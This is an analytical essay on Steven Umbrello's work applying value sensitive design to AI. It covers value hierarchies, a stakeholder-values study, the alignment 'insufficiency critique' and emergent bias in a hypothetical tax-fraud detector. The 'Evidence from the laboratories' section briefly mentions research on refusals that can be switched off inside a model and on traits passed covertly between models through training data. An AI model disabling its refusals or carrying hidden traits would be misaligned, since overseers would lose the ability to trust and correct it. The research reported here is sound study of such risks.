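# Steven Umbrello's research program applying value sensitive design to artificial intelligence

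## What value sensitive design is and why Umbrello applied it to AI

Steven Umbrello is a philosopher of technology. He is managing director of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a research fellow at the University of Turin, and a former postdoctoral fellow at Delft University of Technology, according to *Steven Umbrello*, a profile on the site of 4TU, a federation of Dutch technical universities. Since 2018, much of his work on AI has addressed how the people who build an AI system can take account of human values while designing it, and keep doing so if the system changes after release.

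Umbrello adapts value sensitive design (VSD), a method that Batya Friedman and her colleagues at the University of Washington began to develop in the 1990s. Designers who use VSD consider ethically important human values throughout the design of a technology, instead of checking the finished product against them.

### Friedman's method

In *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, the main statement of the method, Friedman, Kahn and Borning define a value broadly as whatever a person or group considers important in life, such as morning tea or a walk in the woods. They are mostly interested in values with ethical weight, though, and Friedman, Hendry and Borning (2017) made that emphasis explicit in *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods* by adding "with a focus on ethics and morality" to the definition.

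VSD rests on the premise that technology is not value-neutral. Friedman and colleagues hold a moderate version, which they call interactional. An office calendar that shows everyone's appointments in detail makes it easy to hold staff to account and hard for them to keep anything private, whatever its buyers intended. But the outcome also depends on the goals people bring to the technology. A screwdriver is suited to turning screws and can also be used to pry or weed, but it works badly as a pillow. Van den Hoven (2017), in *Ethics for the Digital Age*, retells the starker story of the New York planner Robert Moses, who built parkway overpasses too low for buses, which kept the poorer and mostly non-white residents who relied on buses away from Jones Beach. Scholars still argue about his motives, but the premise does not depend on them, because a bridge that is too low for buses keeps them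 out whether or not anyone intended it.

Value sensitive design considers both direct stakeholders, who use a system or its output, and indirect stakeholders, who don't use it but are affected by it. Developers of medical record systems, for example, have often designed for the insurers, hospitals, doctors and nurses who use the records, and given too little thought to the privacy of patients, who are indirect stakeholders. The same patient would be a direct stakeholder of a care robot. A person can also be both kinds of stakeholder in one system, like an urban planner who runs a traffic simulation and lives in the city it covers. Since almost anyone could claim to be an indirect stakeholder, Friedman and colleagues suggest giving priority to people whom the system affects strongly and to large groups whom it affects somewhat.

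The extra work can turn up things that a study of users would miss. In one project, Friedman's group tested large screens that showed office workers a live view of the plaza outside. They also surveyed 750 people walking through the plaza, in view of the camera, and found that more women than men were concerned about the invasion of privacy.

To help designers notice values that they might overlook, Friedman and colleagues list thirteen that often come up in system design:

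| Value | Working definition, in brief |
|---|---|
| Human welfare | Physical, material and psychological well-being |
| Ownership and property | A right to possess, use, manage, earn from and bequeath an object or information |
| Privacy | A claim or right to determine what others may learn about oneself |
| Freedom from bias | Absence of systematic unfairness to individuals or groups |
| Universal usability | Success for all people as users of information technology |
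| Trust | Expectations between people who can show good will, feel vulnerable and experience betrayal |
| Autonomy | The ability to decide, plan and act towards one's own goals |
| Informed consent | Voluntary agreement by a competent person who understands what is at stake |
| Accountability | The possibility of tracing an action to a particular person or institution |
| Courtesy | Politeness and consideration |
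| Identity | A person's sense of who they are over time |
| Calmness | A peaceful and composed state of mind |
| Environmental sustainability | Ecosystems that meet present needs without compromising future generations |

They offer the list as a prompt, not a complete inventory, and admit that some entries overlap. They also hold that certain values are universal even though cultures express them differently, a claim philosophers dispute.

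Value sensitive design combines three kinds of investigation. In conceptual investigations, designers identify the stakeholders, define values such as trust or privacy, and work out which values conflict. In empirical investigations, they use social science methods, from interviews to heart-rate monitors, to find out what stakeholders value and what they do, which may differ. In technical investigations, they examine how an existing system supports or hinders a value, or build one that supports it better. The investigations have no fixed order, and a result in any of them can lead designers to revisit the others.

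### Consent to cookies

A cookie is a small piece of data that a website stores on a visitor's computer, often to recognise the visitor later. Friedman, Edward Felten and their colleagues wanted a web browser that would let people give informed consent to cookies. Friedman and colleagues use the project to show how the investigations influence one another.

The team began by breaking the concept of informed consent into five criteria, drawing on the Belmont Report, a set of American guidelines for research on human subjects. Someone must disclose the likely benefits and harms. The user must understand them, be competent to decide, and be free of coercion. The user must also have a clear opportunity to accept or decline, and to withdraw later.

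They used these criteria to examine how two browsers, Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer, had treated cookies over the five years from 1995. Users had gained more ways to see and refuse cookies, but in 1999 both browsers still accepted every cookie by default, and neither explained what harm or benefit a particular cookie might bring. Internet Explorer users who wanted to refuse all third-party cookies had to decline them one at a time.

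The team then modified Mozilla, the open-source version of Netscape. They added a sidebar that showed a coloured entry each time a site set a cookie, red for third-party cookies and green for the rest. Clicking an entry opened a tool for managing that cookie.

Trials during development led the team to add a sixth criterion, minimal distraction. Users who constantly face trivial requests may stop paying attention before a serious one arrives, or may start to accept and decline by rote, and in either case their consent means little. The empirical work therefore changed the team's account of informed consent as well as the browser's layout. Friedman and colleagues describe the project as a proof of concept and give no figures on how much better people understood cookies afterwards.

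### From a value to a requirement

The three investigations leave much unspecified about how a designer turns a value like privacy into something an engineer can build. In 2013, Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher at Delft who later became Umbrello's co-author, proposed a tool for this called the value hierarchy, which has three levels. The top level contains values. The middle level contains norms, which are prescriptions or constraints that make a value specific enough to guide design. The bottom level contains design requirements, the concrete properties a system must have to satisfy a norm.

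One of his examples is housing for hens, described in the Delft Design for Values Institute's *From Vague Social / Ethical Values to Concrete Design Requirements* (2018), a report of a lecture he gave. The value is animal welfare. One norm that serves it is that a hen should have enough living space, and one requirement that serves the norm is at least 450 square centimetres of floor per hen. An analyst can also work upwards from requirements to values. In *Design for values*, Van de Poel (2024) does this by asking what each requirement is for the sake of. The 450 square centimetres are for the sake of living space, and the living space is for the sake of welfare. The analyst can therefore reconstruct the values behind a design even if its makers never stated any.

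Neither direction through the hierarchy is a deduction. The floor area in the example is smaller than a sheet of A4 paper, and someone could accept the value and the norm but still reject that number. A member of the lecture audience asked whether a person who cares about animal welfare should be designing a battery cage at all. Van de Poel agreed that the question matters morally but said that his approach, which applies once somebody has decided what to build, does not cover it.

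The lecture report criticizes the scheme for a different reason, that it has no level for deciding what a value means. Van de Poel shows how much this decision can affect a design. Privacy may mean secrecy, control over one's own data, or respect for the expectations of the setting in which one shared it (most people will tell a doctor things that they would not tell an employer). If the makers of a health app take privacy to mean secrecy, they would collect as little data as possible and delete it after a while. If they take it to mean control, they need an interface where users grant and revoke permissions, and a database that records those permissions. If they take it to mean respect for the setting, they have to establish the norms of sharing beforehand and build them into the app. Van de Poel now treats this choice as a separate step before specification and keeps the hierarchy at three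 levels.

### Moral overload and responsible innovation

Designers who work with several values soon find requirements that conflict. A lighter car uses less energy, but airbags and anti-lock brakes add weight. Moral overload occurs when nobody can satisfy several important values or obligations together. Designers can trade the values off, set a minimum for each, specify one of them in another acceptable way, or invent something that removes the conflict. Van den Hoven argues that innovation is sometimes a duty. If we cannot meet two obligations today but could meet both later by innovating, we ought to start innovating today. He acknowledges that this duty is odd because it can bind us even when success is not guaranteed. He takes no position on whether such solutions are mere technical fixes for moral problems, as some people believe.

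This duty is central to his account of responsible innovation, the policy and research movement that asks developers to anticipate social effects and involve the public while a technology can still be changed. Van den Hoven, in *Responsible Innovation in brief*, traces the term to a Dutch Research Council program of around 2006, after which the European Union built the idea into its research funding. He distinguishes a procedural sense, in which the process is accountable, inclusive and transparent, from a substantive one, in which the resulting products accommodate moral values. VSD is a design method within responsible innovation that gives engineers a procedure for pursuing the movement's aim.

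Van den Hoven's evidence that engineers need value-conscious design consists largely of failures. The upper house of the Dutch parliament rejected a plan to put a smart electricity meter in every home, because a meter that can take a reading every seven seconds reveals a lot about what people do there, including, with some effort, which film they watched. It also rejected a national electronic patient record, after ten years of preparation and an estimated 300 million euros in spending. Van den Hoven thinks these problems would probably not have arisen if the engineers had taken privacy seriously from the start. That is plausible, but neither project used value-conscious design, so they cannot show how well it would have worked. He also notes that any method that starts early faces the Collingridge dilemma, in which designers have little information about a technology's effects while they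 have plenty of freedom to change it, and have lost most of that freedom by the time they have the information.

### The 2018 chapter on intelligent agents

*A Value-Sensitive Design Approach to Intelligent Agents*, a book chapter by Umbrello and Angelo Frank De Bellis (2018), argues for applying VSD to AI. They use "intelligent agents" loosely, to cover self-driving vehicles, military robots, care robots, smart home devices and software that analyses large bodies of data. They think the question of who is responsible if something goes wrong usually comes too late, and that designers should ask how to steer the technology before anything goes wrong.

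Umbrello and De Bellis build on the philosopher Neelke Doorn, who distinguished several ways of assigning responsibility for technology. On a merit-based approach, people receive praise or blame for what they did. Umbrello and De Bellis object that fear of blame discourages engineers from trying anything risky and creative. They add that the approach works poorly when many professionals contribute to one agent, because a person may have helped to cause an accident without being morally at fault. A rights-based approach protects potential victims through strict liability and informed consent. The worry with this approach is that users seldom understand a new technology well enough to consent to it, that a reluctant majority could stop its development, and that developers might pay objectors to drop their objections.

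The comparison is somewhat lopsided, because liability rules settle who must answer for a harm, while VSD is meant to make the harm less likely. A manufacturer would probably need both, since Umbrello and De Bellis accept that VSD cannot account for every future consequence. Informed consent is also the central value of Friedman's own cookie project. Umbrello and De Bellis reply that VSD never relies on consent alone, because the other investigations can make up for consent's weaknesses. The argument does support the more modest conclusion that the prospect of blame gives a designer very little guidance on what to build.

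For an intelligent agent, the conceptual investigation would establish who the stakeholders are and what moral conduct they expect of it. The designers of a self-driving car, for example, would have to decide when the interests of its passengers should give way to those of everyone on the road, and how far to combine fixed traffic rules with judgement about particular cases. Umbrello and De Bellis hope that this will keep engineers from programming in their own moral beliefs. The empirical investigation would look at whether people in practice accept the agent as a moral being or see only software and hardware, whether it improves their lives, and whether it behaves consistently. The technical investigation would settle what form the agent takes (a robot, a program, a set of household devices) and test it in controlled settings that resemble real ones.

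Their best illustration of the loop is a care robot that helps an elderly person with daily tasks, an example they take from the robot ethicist Aimee van Wynsberghe. If the designers first decide that the robot must ask permission before every small task, they may soon learn that the constant requests get in the way of the help and frustrate users. They would then need to go back and record how robot and user behave together, and perhaps reconsider what the robot is for. Friedman's team drew much the same lesson from the browser, that asking for consent too often defeats its purpose. But Friedman's team had built and tested their browser, whereas the care robot example is hypothetical.

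Umbrello and De Bellis write that VSD may be a "less-than-optimal" method, and that another approach, such as participatory design, or a mixture of methods might suit AI better. They also state that nobody had yet applied VSD to the design of intelligent agents or adjusted it for them, and they call their own treatment rudimentary. They argue for going ahead anyway, partly because AI is developing fast and the risks of building it without such guidance are high. They add that VSD is already available and similar enough to what engineers do to fit into their existing practice.

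The chapter treats learning as one capability among several, alongside interacting with the surroundings and making novel decisions, and gives it little separate attention. Its remedy for unexpected behaviour is the usual process of testing the agent, finding the fault and correcting it in the next version. That works for a browser, which does not alter its own design after people install it, but an agent that learns may keep changing after testing ends. Umbrello and De Bellis still left the three investigations as Friedman had described them. Umbrello made changes for machine learning only in his later work with Van de Poel.

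## Whose values should guide the design

Designers who use VSD have to find out what stakeholders value, but AI affects so many people that no team could interview them all. In *Beneficial Artificial Intelligence Coordination by Means of a Value Sensitive Design Approach*, Umbrello (2019) used the records of a public inquiry instead.

### The House of Lords evidence

In June 2017 the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the British Parliament, appointed a temporary committee to study the economic, social and ethical effects of AI. The committee collected 223 written submissions and 57 oral testimonies from academics, charities, think tanks, public bodies and companies, and published its report in April 2018. Umbrello read all the evidence and recorded the values in it.

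Umbrello worked through the value hierarchy in both directions. He counted a value, such as transparency, when a witness named it, and inferred the underlying value when a witness asked only for a norm or a technical measure. He identified diversity and inclusivity only by inference, usually from proposals, such as checking whether a system's data sets are diverse, that were meant to secure some other value.

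He ended up with twelve values. The table shows how many submissions supported each one, and the totals are the sums of his rows.

| Value | Academics | Charities and think tanks | Public bodies | Companies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 62 | 27 | 13 | 44 | 146 |
| Control | 65 | 35 | 7 | 34 | 141 |
| Security | 44 | 33 | 9 | 35 | 121 |
| Consent | 35 | 25 | 5 | 19 | 84 |
| Accountability | 35 | 10 | 10 | 25 | 80 |
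| Responsibility | 41 | 15 | 4 | 18 | 78 |
| Diversity | 26 | 14 | 5 | 24 | 69 |
| Efficiency | 19 | 16 | 5 | 19 | 59 |
| Data privacy | 9 | 5 | 5 | 14 | 33 |
| Inclusivity | 7 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 23 |
| Accessibility | 4 | 5 | 3 | 7 | 19 |
| Explainability | 5 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 15 |

The table's figure for data privacy is probably wrong. Umbrello writes that data privacy came third, but the 33 submissions in the table would place it ninth. In his bar chart of the same data, eleven of the twelve columns match the table. The remaining column, which must be data privacy, adds up to 127 (46 academics, 36 charities and think tanks, 8 public bodies and 37 companies), which would put it third, just ahead of security.

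The order at the top also depends on who gave evidence. Academics and charities mentioned control more often than transparency, and transparency leads overall only because companies and public bodies favoured it. The order depends, too, on how finely Umbrello divided the values. If he had merged accountability with responsibility, the combined value would have had between 80 and 158 supporters, depending on the overlap, and 158 would have been enough for first place.

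Umbrello concludes that groups with different interests share values that could help them coordinate the design of AI. The counts support a weaker conclusion, because people can agree on a word and want different things. He notes that witnesses who wanted transparency often asked for access to source code, which doesn't reveal why a system made a particular decision or what data it used. The law professor Chris Reed told the committee that transparency could mean explaining the decision process before anyone uses the system, or discovering it afterwards by testing. A company might accept the testing but resist the advance explanation. Friedman, Harbers and colleagues (2021) report in *Eight grand challenges for value sensitive design from the 2016 Lorentz workshop* that getting all parties to mean the same thing by a value was still an open problem when 41 researchers met in 2016 to set an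 agenda for VSD.

Umbrello acknowledges several limits. The witnesses were experts, not a sample of the people AI affects, and he says a representative group would have to match the population in age, gender, occupation, education and family size. He did no technical investigation, so the study can't show whether one system could satisfy all twelve values. He also mentions no second reader who checked his inferences, which matters most for the values that no witness named.

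Even a better sample could not establish which values should prevail, because it would only record which ones people mention. Accessibility received about a third as many mentions as efficiency, but that doesn't entitle a designer to shut some people out of a service to make it run faster. Umbrello partly anticipates this problem when he says that the values he found should not take priority over designers' own conceptual investigations, which may bring up values that stakeholders overlook. That is sensible, but it leaves the final judgement to the designers, and in 2018 he had hoped that VSD would keep engineers from programming in their own moral beliefs.

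### Universal values or virtues

If some values hold for everyone, designers can check their own judgement against them without counting how often each value is mentioned. VSD's founders name human well-being, justice and dignity as three such values.

Umbrello has relied on this claim without being convinced by it. In the House of Lords study he treats the values at the top of the hierarchy as objective, the same in every context and culture. He then cites an argument that values are intersubjective, or established by people among themselves, and lists the assumption of universality as a limitation of the study. In work from 2018 and 2020 he argued that designers should draw on moral imagination more than on theories of moral law. In another 2018 paper he discusses the problems that moral intuitions cause for VSD. He thinks they are especially troublesome when designers consult people about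 emerging technologies, so asking stakeholders is not a safe substitute for universal values.

Wessel Reijers and Bert Gordijn criticised the foundations of VSD more directly in 2019. Umbrello (2020) summarises their case in *Combinatory and Complementary Practices of Values and Virtues in Design* before replying to it. They argue that if a value is whatever people consider important, designers may end up serving mere preferences, and that a ready-made list of values is arbitrary. They use voting as an example. In Van de Poel's hierarchy, democracy is the value, "one person, one vote" is the norm, and one voting pass per voter is the requirement. They argue that the hierarchy doesn't explain why democracy is worth having, except that stakeholders want it. They also think VSD focuses too much on the artefact and neglects the training, laws and professional codes around it.

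Reijers and Gordijn's alternative, virtuous practice design, starts by collecting stories from the people who make, use or regulate a technology about what they count as doing the job well. Researchers then assess those practices against a set of virtues from the philosopher Shannon Vallor, and recommend changes to the practice as well as the device. Reijers and Gordijn apply the method to military drones, using the virtues of perspective, empathy and justice. They suggest moving control centres into vehicles in the combat zone, and giving pilots a legal right to refuse certain orders if they can justify the refusal in court.

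Umbrello replies that all of this is compatible with VSD. Designers already use stories to find out what stakeholders value, and a set of prompt cards, the Envisioning Cards, to think about long-term effects. Van de Poel tells designers to examine the reasons for a value, not to rely on stakeholders' wishes alone. Designers can also combine VSD with whatever moral theory suits the case, as others have done with just war theory for the controls of a missile system and care ethics for care robots. Umbrello adds that the drone proposals are too general for an engineer to build from, and concludes that virtuous practice design might become a useful method within VSD.

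He is persuasive on compatibility, since a designer can obviously study both a drone and the training of its pilots. He does less well against the charge of arbitrariness. If VSD can accommodate any moral theory, somebody must still choose the theory, and a believer in just war and a pacifist would probably not design the same missile controls. Umbrello points to the three universal values as VSD's moral commitment, but in the same article he calls the whole question of universal values "dubious". A commitment to justice may well be right. It still needs an argument, and Umbrello says that VSD rightly leaves that debate to moral theorists. (Reijers and Gordijn have a similar problem, because somebody has to choose Vallor's virtues too.)

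### The insufficiency critique

In July 2026 Umbrello returned to the question of who chooses, this time with the large AI companies in mind. Umbrello (2026), in *Industry Self-Flagging and the Insufficiency Critique of Alignment*, an editorial in his own institute's journal, takes its central idea from *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI of May 2026. The Pope objected to a few people deciding what counts as moral for AI, even if they make it behave better, and called for open discussion of the ethical frameworks behind these systems. Umbrello turns this into an argument about alignment, the effort to make an AI system act on intended goals and values:

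1. An AI system necessarily carries some moral vision, through what it refuses, recommends, classifies and optimises.
2. Whoever controls its training and alignment determines that vision.
3. Unless the public deliberates politically over that choice, a small group's moral vision becomes the ethical default for everyone.

He concludes that alignment is necessary but insufficient, because even complete success would leave the public without a say in which values the techniques serve. He does not claim that the techniques fail or that the research is illegitimate. He also distinguishes his argument from calls for democratic input into AI, which he thinks usually concern how people use and regulate a system rather than which values go into the model.

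The first premise is VSD's old claim that technology is not neutral. OpenAI accepts something close to this, writing in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that intelligence alone does not determine which ethical trade-offs a model should make.

The companies' own documents also support much of the second premise. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), published in January, sets out the values and character the company wants Claude to have. It runs to about 20,000 words and plays a direct role in training, according to the notes to a *Scaling Laws* podcast episode by Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026). (Askell leads Anthropic's work on Claude's personality.) OpenAI's counterpart, the Model Spec, was reorganised in October 2026 around faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care, as the company announced in *An updated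 Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model within the limits set by both. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change, and people from across its departments approve the final text.

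OpenAI's control is incomplete, though. The company admits that training can inadvertently teach a model behaviour that conflicts with the Spec, and it lets users and developers override many of the defaults. It says that if it trained models to obey or refuse according to its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Deferring to users reduces what the company decides for them, but OpenAI still sets the hard rules and the defaults, and most users probably leave the defaults unchanged.

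On the third premise, Scientific American reports that hundreds of millions of people talk to AI chatbots every week, so a default can reach many people. But they use different chatbots, and companies write different documents, so the "small group" is several small groups competing with each other.

The three premises describe who chooses the values and how far the choice reaches. Even if all three are true, the conclusion that something is missing needs a further premise, that a few people have no right to make such a choice without the public. Umbrello comes close to saying this when he refers to the public process that "ought to determine" the values. He derives the requirement for such a process from Catholic social teaching, in particular the common good and subsidiarity (the principle that decisions belong at the most local level able to make them). Readers outside that tradition would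 want other grounds. Democratic theory probably offers some, since people generally expect a say in rules they have to live under.

But newspapers and publishers also choose values in private, and few people think a newspaper needs public permission for its editorial line. The missing premise must therefore be about how AI is different. Scale and a shortage of alternatives are plausible differences. The Pope's phrase "invisible infrastructure" suggests another, that people may not notice the values at work. Publishing a constitution or a Model Spec partly addresses that last concern, because outsiders can read the document and object to it, but it doesn't address the shortage of alternatives.

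### Evidence from the laboratories

Much of Umbrello's editorial discusses papers from Apple, Microsoft AI, Anthropic and researchers affiliated with them. He argues that the laboratories have themselves reached the Pope's diagnosis, so engineers can no longer dismiss it as the view of outsiders.

Most of these papers report technical failures. In one from 2025, now of historical interest, reasoning models broke down on puzzles above a certain complexity. Others concern refusals that researchers could switch off inside a model, and traits that passed from one model to another through apparently unrelated training data. Umbrello calls such failures structural, meaning that more data or computing power is unlikely to fix them. Even if he is right, they are still failures of technique, and he insists that his critique holds even where the techniques work. His argument would therefore be just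 as strong if every fault were fixed, so the faults can't be evidence for it.

Microsoft AI's researchers describe risks that arise when people believe a system is conscious, regardless of the system's values. These risks suggest that good values are not enough, but they are not a reason to let the public choose those values. Anthropic's paper on the automation of AI research is more relevant, because Umbrello reads it as evidence that fewer and fewer people will decide what AI becomes.

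A speech by Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, would have supported Umbrello's conclusion better than any result about puzzles. Olah spoke at the Vatican when the Pope presented the encyclical. In *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"* (2026), he says that every leading laboratory faces commercial and geopolitical pressures that can conflict with doing the right thing. He adds that the choice of an AI's character is more clearly a question for the humanities, religion, philosophy and "society at large" than for computer science.

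### What the companies have asked the public

Both companies have consulted outsiders. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. Each participant ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on contentious subjects and explained their choices, without having read the Model Spec. OpenAI then had one of its models rank the same answers according to the Spec. Participants agreed with the model about 80% of the time, and most disagreements involved political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

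The 80% measures only agreement with one model's interpretation of the Spec, on prompts OpenAI selected, among people who could read English. Participants judged the answers individually, so this was a survey of preferences, not the deliberation Umbrello wants. OpenAI's researchers turned the disagreements into proposed changes. After an internal review, the company adopted some, deferred others and set the rest aside, without taking the final proposals back to the participants. It lists "legitimacy concerns" among the limitations, because people may find it hard to interpret a process with so many automated parts.

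Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026) reports discussions with members of more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, including clergy and philosophers. The company plans to add lawyers, psychologists and civic institutions. According to the Cosmos Institute, it has held more than a dozen such gatherings. A participant told Scientific American that Anthropic staff had said the questions had become "too big for us".

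These talks have had some effect on the company's research. After one session on how mentors help people keep to their values, Anthropic gave Claude a tool that returned a reminder of its ethical commitments during a task. The company reports markedly less misaligned behaviour on several internal tests, though it doesn't yet know how much of that came from the reminder and how much from the pause. The idea is useful for making a model keep to its values, but Anthropic says only that it hopes the conversations "might inform" the constitution when it comes to choosing those values.

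### Power and the authority to decide

A consultation can give a developer good information without giving the public any authority. Both companies chose whom to ask and what to ask them, and made the final decisions themselves. A simple test of authority is whether the public could have forced a change that the company disliked. The public could not do so through OpenAI's survey, and the company says it is less likely to adopt changes to rules that rank higher in its hierarchy.

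Umbrello offers VSD as part of the remedy, calling it a "tested methodological framework" for the missing deliberation. The method's founders, Friedman and colleagues, are more cautious. They acknowledge that VSD projects have not directly addressed power, and that many have assumed that the team's habits, its organisation's policies or the law would support doing the right thing. They also point out that researchers decide which stakeholders to hear from, in what order and how. A company could carry out every step of VSD and still control the result.

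*Value Sensitive Design and power in socio-technical ecosystems* (Jacobs, Kurtz and colleagues, 2021) describes how Apple's control over the iPhone limited app developers. Some apps got around Apple's limits on location data by reading the hardware addresses of nearby network devices and looking them up in public databases. In 2017 Apple cut off access to those addresses. Users gained privacy, but legitimate apps that offered network tools stopped working, and their developers had no chance to protect privacy in a way that kept the apps working. Jacobs and colleagues conclude that meaningful use of VSD is almost impossible for developers in that position, because the platform's owner largely defines what privacy means.

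A firm that builds its product on someone else's language model seems to be in much the same position. It can consult its own stakeholders carefully, but only about choices the model's developer has left open. The Apple case also shows why people may tolerate this, since a powerful company can improve privacy for millions of users at once. The insufficiency critique is aimed at such cases, where the outcome is good but the people affected had no part in it.

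Jacobs and colleagues compare this with blockchains, shared ledgers that no single company controls. After a thief took about $55 million in assets on the Ethereum network, its core developers released an update that reversed the theft. They put trust in the community ahead of the rule that nobody may alter the ledger. Most of the people running the network adopted the update, but a minority refused and kept running the old version. Spreading power out gave the dissenters a real choice, but it also split the system. Users of a company's AI model can switch to a competitor, but they normally can't keep the old version running on their own terms.

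Umbrello would probably reply that he never proposed to leave the matter to developers. He describes VSD as one of several programmes that others could extend, and he wants international bodies, professional associations and universities to create ways for the public to deliberate. The House of Lords committee is a modest precedent. It was independent of the companies, put its hearings on the public record and drew a formal response from the government, although it could only make recommendations. Umbrello does not explain how his new bodies would settle disagreements or what would oblige a company to follow them. Jacobs and colleagues would give part of that work to regulators, who, unlike universities, can compel companies to act.

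## What changes when a system learns

Even if a public body settled which values an AI system should serve, designers would still have to build the system to serve them, and a system that learns may stop doing so after they have finished. In *Mapping value sensitive design onto AI for social good principles*, Umbrello and Van de Poel (2021) argue that VSD needs several changes to handle this problem, which they introduce with the example of an imaginary tax office.

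### The tax-fraud detector

The office wants software that picks out tax returns for inspection. It builds an artificial neural network, a program that passes its inputs through many weighted connections and adjusts the weights as it learns. The inputs might include the tax owed, the exemptions claimed, any past suspicion of fraud, and personal details such as age, sex and address. The output is a yes or a no. Freedom from bias, which is on Friedman's list, is an obvious value here.

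Ordinary VSD would have the designers leave ethnicity out of the inputs, along with postcodes, which can act as a proxy for it. They would also check the training data, which may represent some groups badly. If the network learns from the past decisions of experienced officials, it may also pick up their prejudices. Umbrello and Van de Poel argue that even if the designers deal with all of these problems, the network could still behave as if it followed a biased rule, although nobody wrote that rule and no single input reveals it. For example, a combination of age, exemptions and income might single out one immigrant community.

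They call such a bias emergent when it is an unintended and unforeseen result of how the system learned, and opaque when people can't readily detect it by inspecting the network. An emergent bias may not stay opaque for long if a simple count of who gets flagged exposes it.

The example is hypothetical, so it shows that exclusion can fail but not how often. They don't think the problem is hopeless. The designers could, for instance, train the network to select cases fairly as well as to find fraud.

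They describe a second way of training the detector, in which the office reports back which inspections uncovered fraud, and mistakenly call it unsupervised learning. Unsupervised learning normally means finding patterns in data that come without correct answers. Inspection results are correct answers, so learning from a file of them is supervised learning. If the detector keeps choosing whom to inspect and adjusts to the results, it is doing reinforcement learning, a term they add in brackets at one point. The mistake doesn't harm their argument, but correcting it makes a further risk easier to see. A detector that chooses whom to inspect learns only about the returns it selects, so if it wrongly ignores one group, nobody inspects that group and the office gets no results that could correct the error.

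### How a system loses a value

Saying that a system has lost a value requires an account of what it means for a system to have one. Van de Poel sets two conditions for a system to embody a value. It must have been designed for that value, and because of that design, it must serve the value when people use it properly. A sea dike embodies safety. A badly designed pacemaker doesn't embody well-being, because it fails to help the patient. A bread knife can kill, but it doesn't embody killing, because nobody designed it for that.

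A system disembodies a value when it originally embodied the value but then adapts itself so that it no longer serves that value under normal circumstances. A detector that starts out fair and becomes biased through retraining has disembodied fairness, whereas one that is biased from its first day is like the pacemaker, because it never embodied fairness. A good enough test before launch could catch the initial bias but not bias that retraining introduces later.

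On this account, harm that designers never intended doesn't count as a value of the system, but van de Poel argues that they still acquire an obligation to redesign the system once such harm occurs systematically. His example is a recommender system that traps people in echo chambers. Designers can hardly meet that obligation without looking at what the system does in use, and he thinks the need to look is greater for AI. He holds in *AI, Control and Unintended Consequences* that systems that learn are more prone to unintended consequences than traditional ones, and harder to control.

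### Norms, limits and a longer process

Umbrello and Van de Poel's first change is to fill the middle level of the value hierarchy with norms specific to AI. They take seven principles of AI for Social Good (AI4SG) from the philosopher Luciano Floridi, Josh Cowls and their colleagues.

| AI4SG norm | What it asks of designers | Use against learned bias |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifiability and incremental deployment | State requirements that a test could show to be unmet, and release the system in small steps | Emergence |
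| Safeguards against the manipulation of predictors | Stop people gaming the inputs, and avoid relying on indicators that don't cause the outcome | None stated |
| Receiver-contextualised intervention | Suit interventions to users' abilities and goals, and leave them options | None stated |
| Receiver-contextualised explanation and transparent purposes | Explain the system's workings and aims in terms its audience can follow | Opacity |
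| Privacy protection and data subject consent | Respect people's wishes about how the system stores and uses their data | None stated |
| Situational fairness | Remove irrelevant variables and their proxies from the data | Known sources of bias only |
| Human-friendly semanticisation | Keep the system from giving things meanings that don't match people's own | Opacity |

The answer to emergence is much clearer than the answer to opacity. Releasing a system in steps gives designers repeated chances to notice effects they did not foresee, but requiring an explanation does not make a neural network explainable. Umbrello and Van de Poel accept that the norms will sometimes rule out a machine learning technique altogether. For the tax office, that might mean using a short list of readable rules and perhaps catching less fraud.

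Their second change separates promoted values from respected values. Promoted values come from the United Nations Sustainable Development Goals, and designers turn them into criteria to satisfy as far as possible. Respected values are human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability, which an expert group advising the European Union identified for AI. Designers turn these into constraints that any acceptable design must meet. Stakeholders in the particular setting may add values.

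If the office trains the detector to pursue both fairness and fraud detection, as Umbrello and Van de Poel suggested earlier, it may give up some fairness for a large enough gain in fraud detected. If fairness is a constraint, the office can't make that trade. Umbrello and Van de Poel also want both kinds of value because a harmless system may do no good, and a company may advertise a worthy goal to excuse a system that violates basic principles. The second worry is realistic because the goals are broad enough for almost any product to claim one, though they at least come from an agreement between governments rather than a company's private list.

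The third change extends VSD over the system's whole life. The process has four phases. Designers analyse the context, including the people affected and their social and political norms. They identify the values, which involves judging which ones the design ought to uphold as well as asking people what they hold. They then formulate design requirements, for which the value hierarchy is useful. Finally they build and test prototypes, and this phase continues after release. If the system later fails to serve its values or has unforeseen side effects, the designers redesign it and go through the phases again. (The 2021 article illustrates the process with a German coronavirus app.)

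### A worked example with invented figures

Suppose the tax office's detector flags 5% of returns from each of two groups, A and B, at launch. The office requires that neither group's rate be more than 1.25 times the other's. A year later it retrains the detector on inspection results, and the new version flags 8% of group A and 4% of group B. The ratio has risen from 1 to 2, exceeding the limit, so the office restores the earlier version and begins another round of design. The office can notice the change without understanding the network, although someone may have to understand it to find the cause.

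The limit doesn't show whether the new rates are unfair. If inspectors find fraud in half of the flagged returns from each group, they catch 400 cases in group A and 200 in group B, and the detector may have picked up a real difference in cheating. People would probably disagree about whether this result is unfair, since an honest member of group A is still roughly twice as likely to be inspected (assuming that fraud is rare in both groups). If inspectors instead find fraud in a quarter of group A's flagged returns and half of group B's, they catch 200 cases in each group but inspect 600 honest people in group A and only 200 in group B, which most people would call unfair. The office also can't tell how much fraud it is missing unless it inspects some unflagged returns at random.

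Other problems would never trigger the limit. If the detector flagged 20% of both groups, the ratio would be 1, even though four times as many people would face inspection as at launch. The limit can also give false alarms. With only 100 returns per group, a difference between eight flags and four could easily be due to chance.

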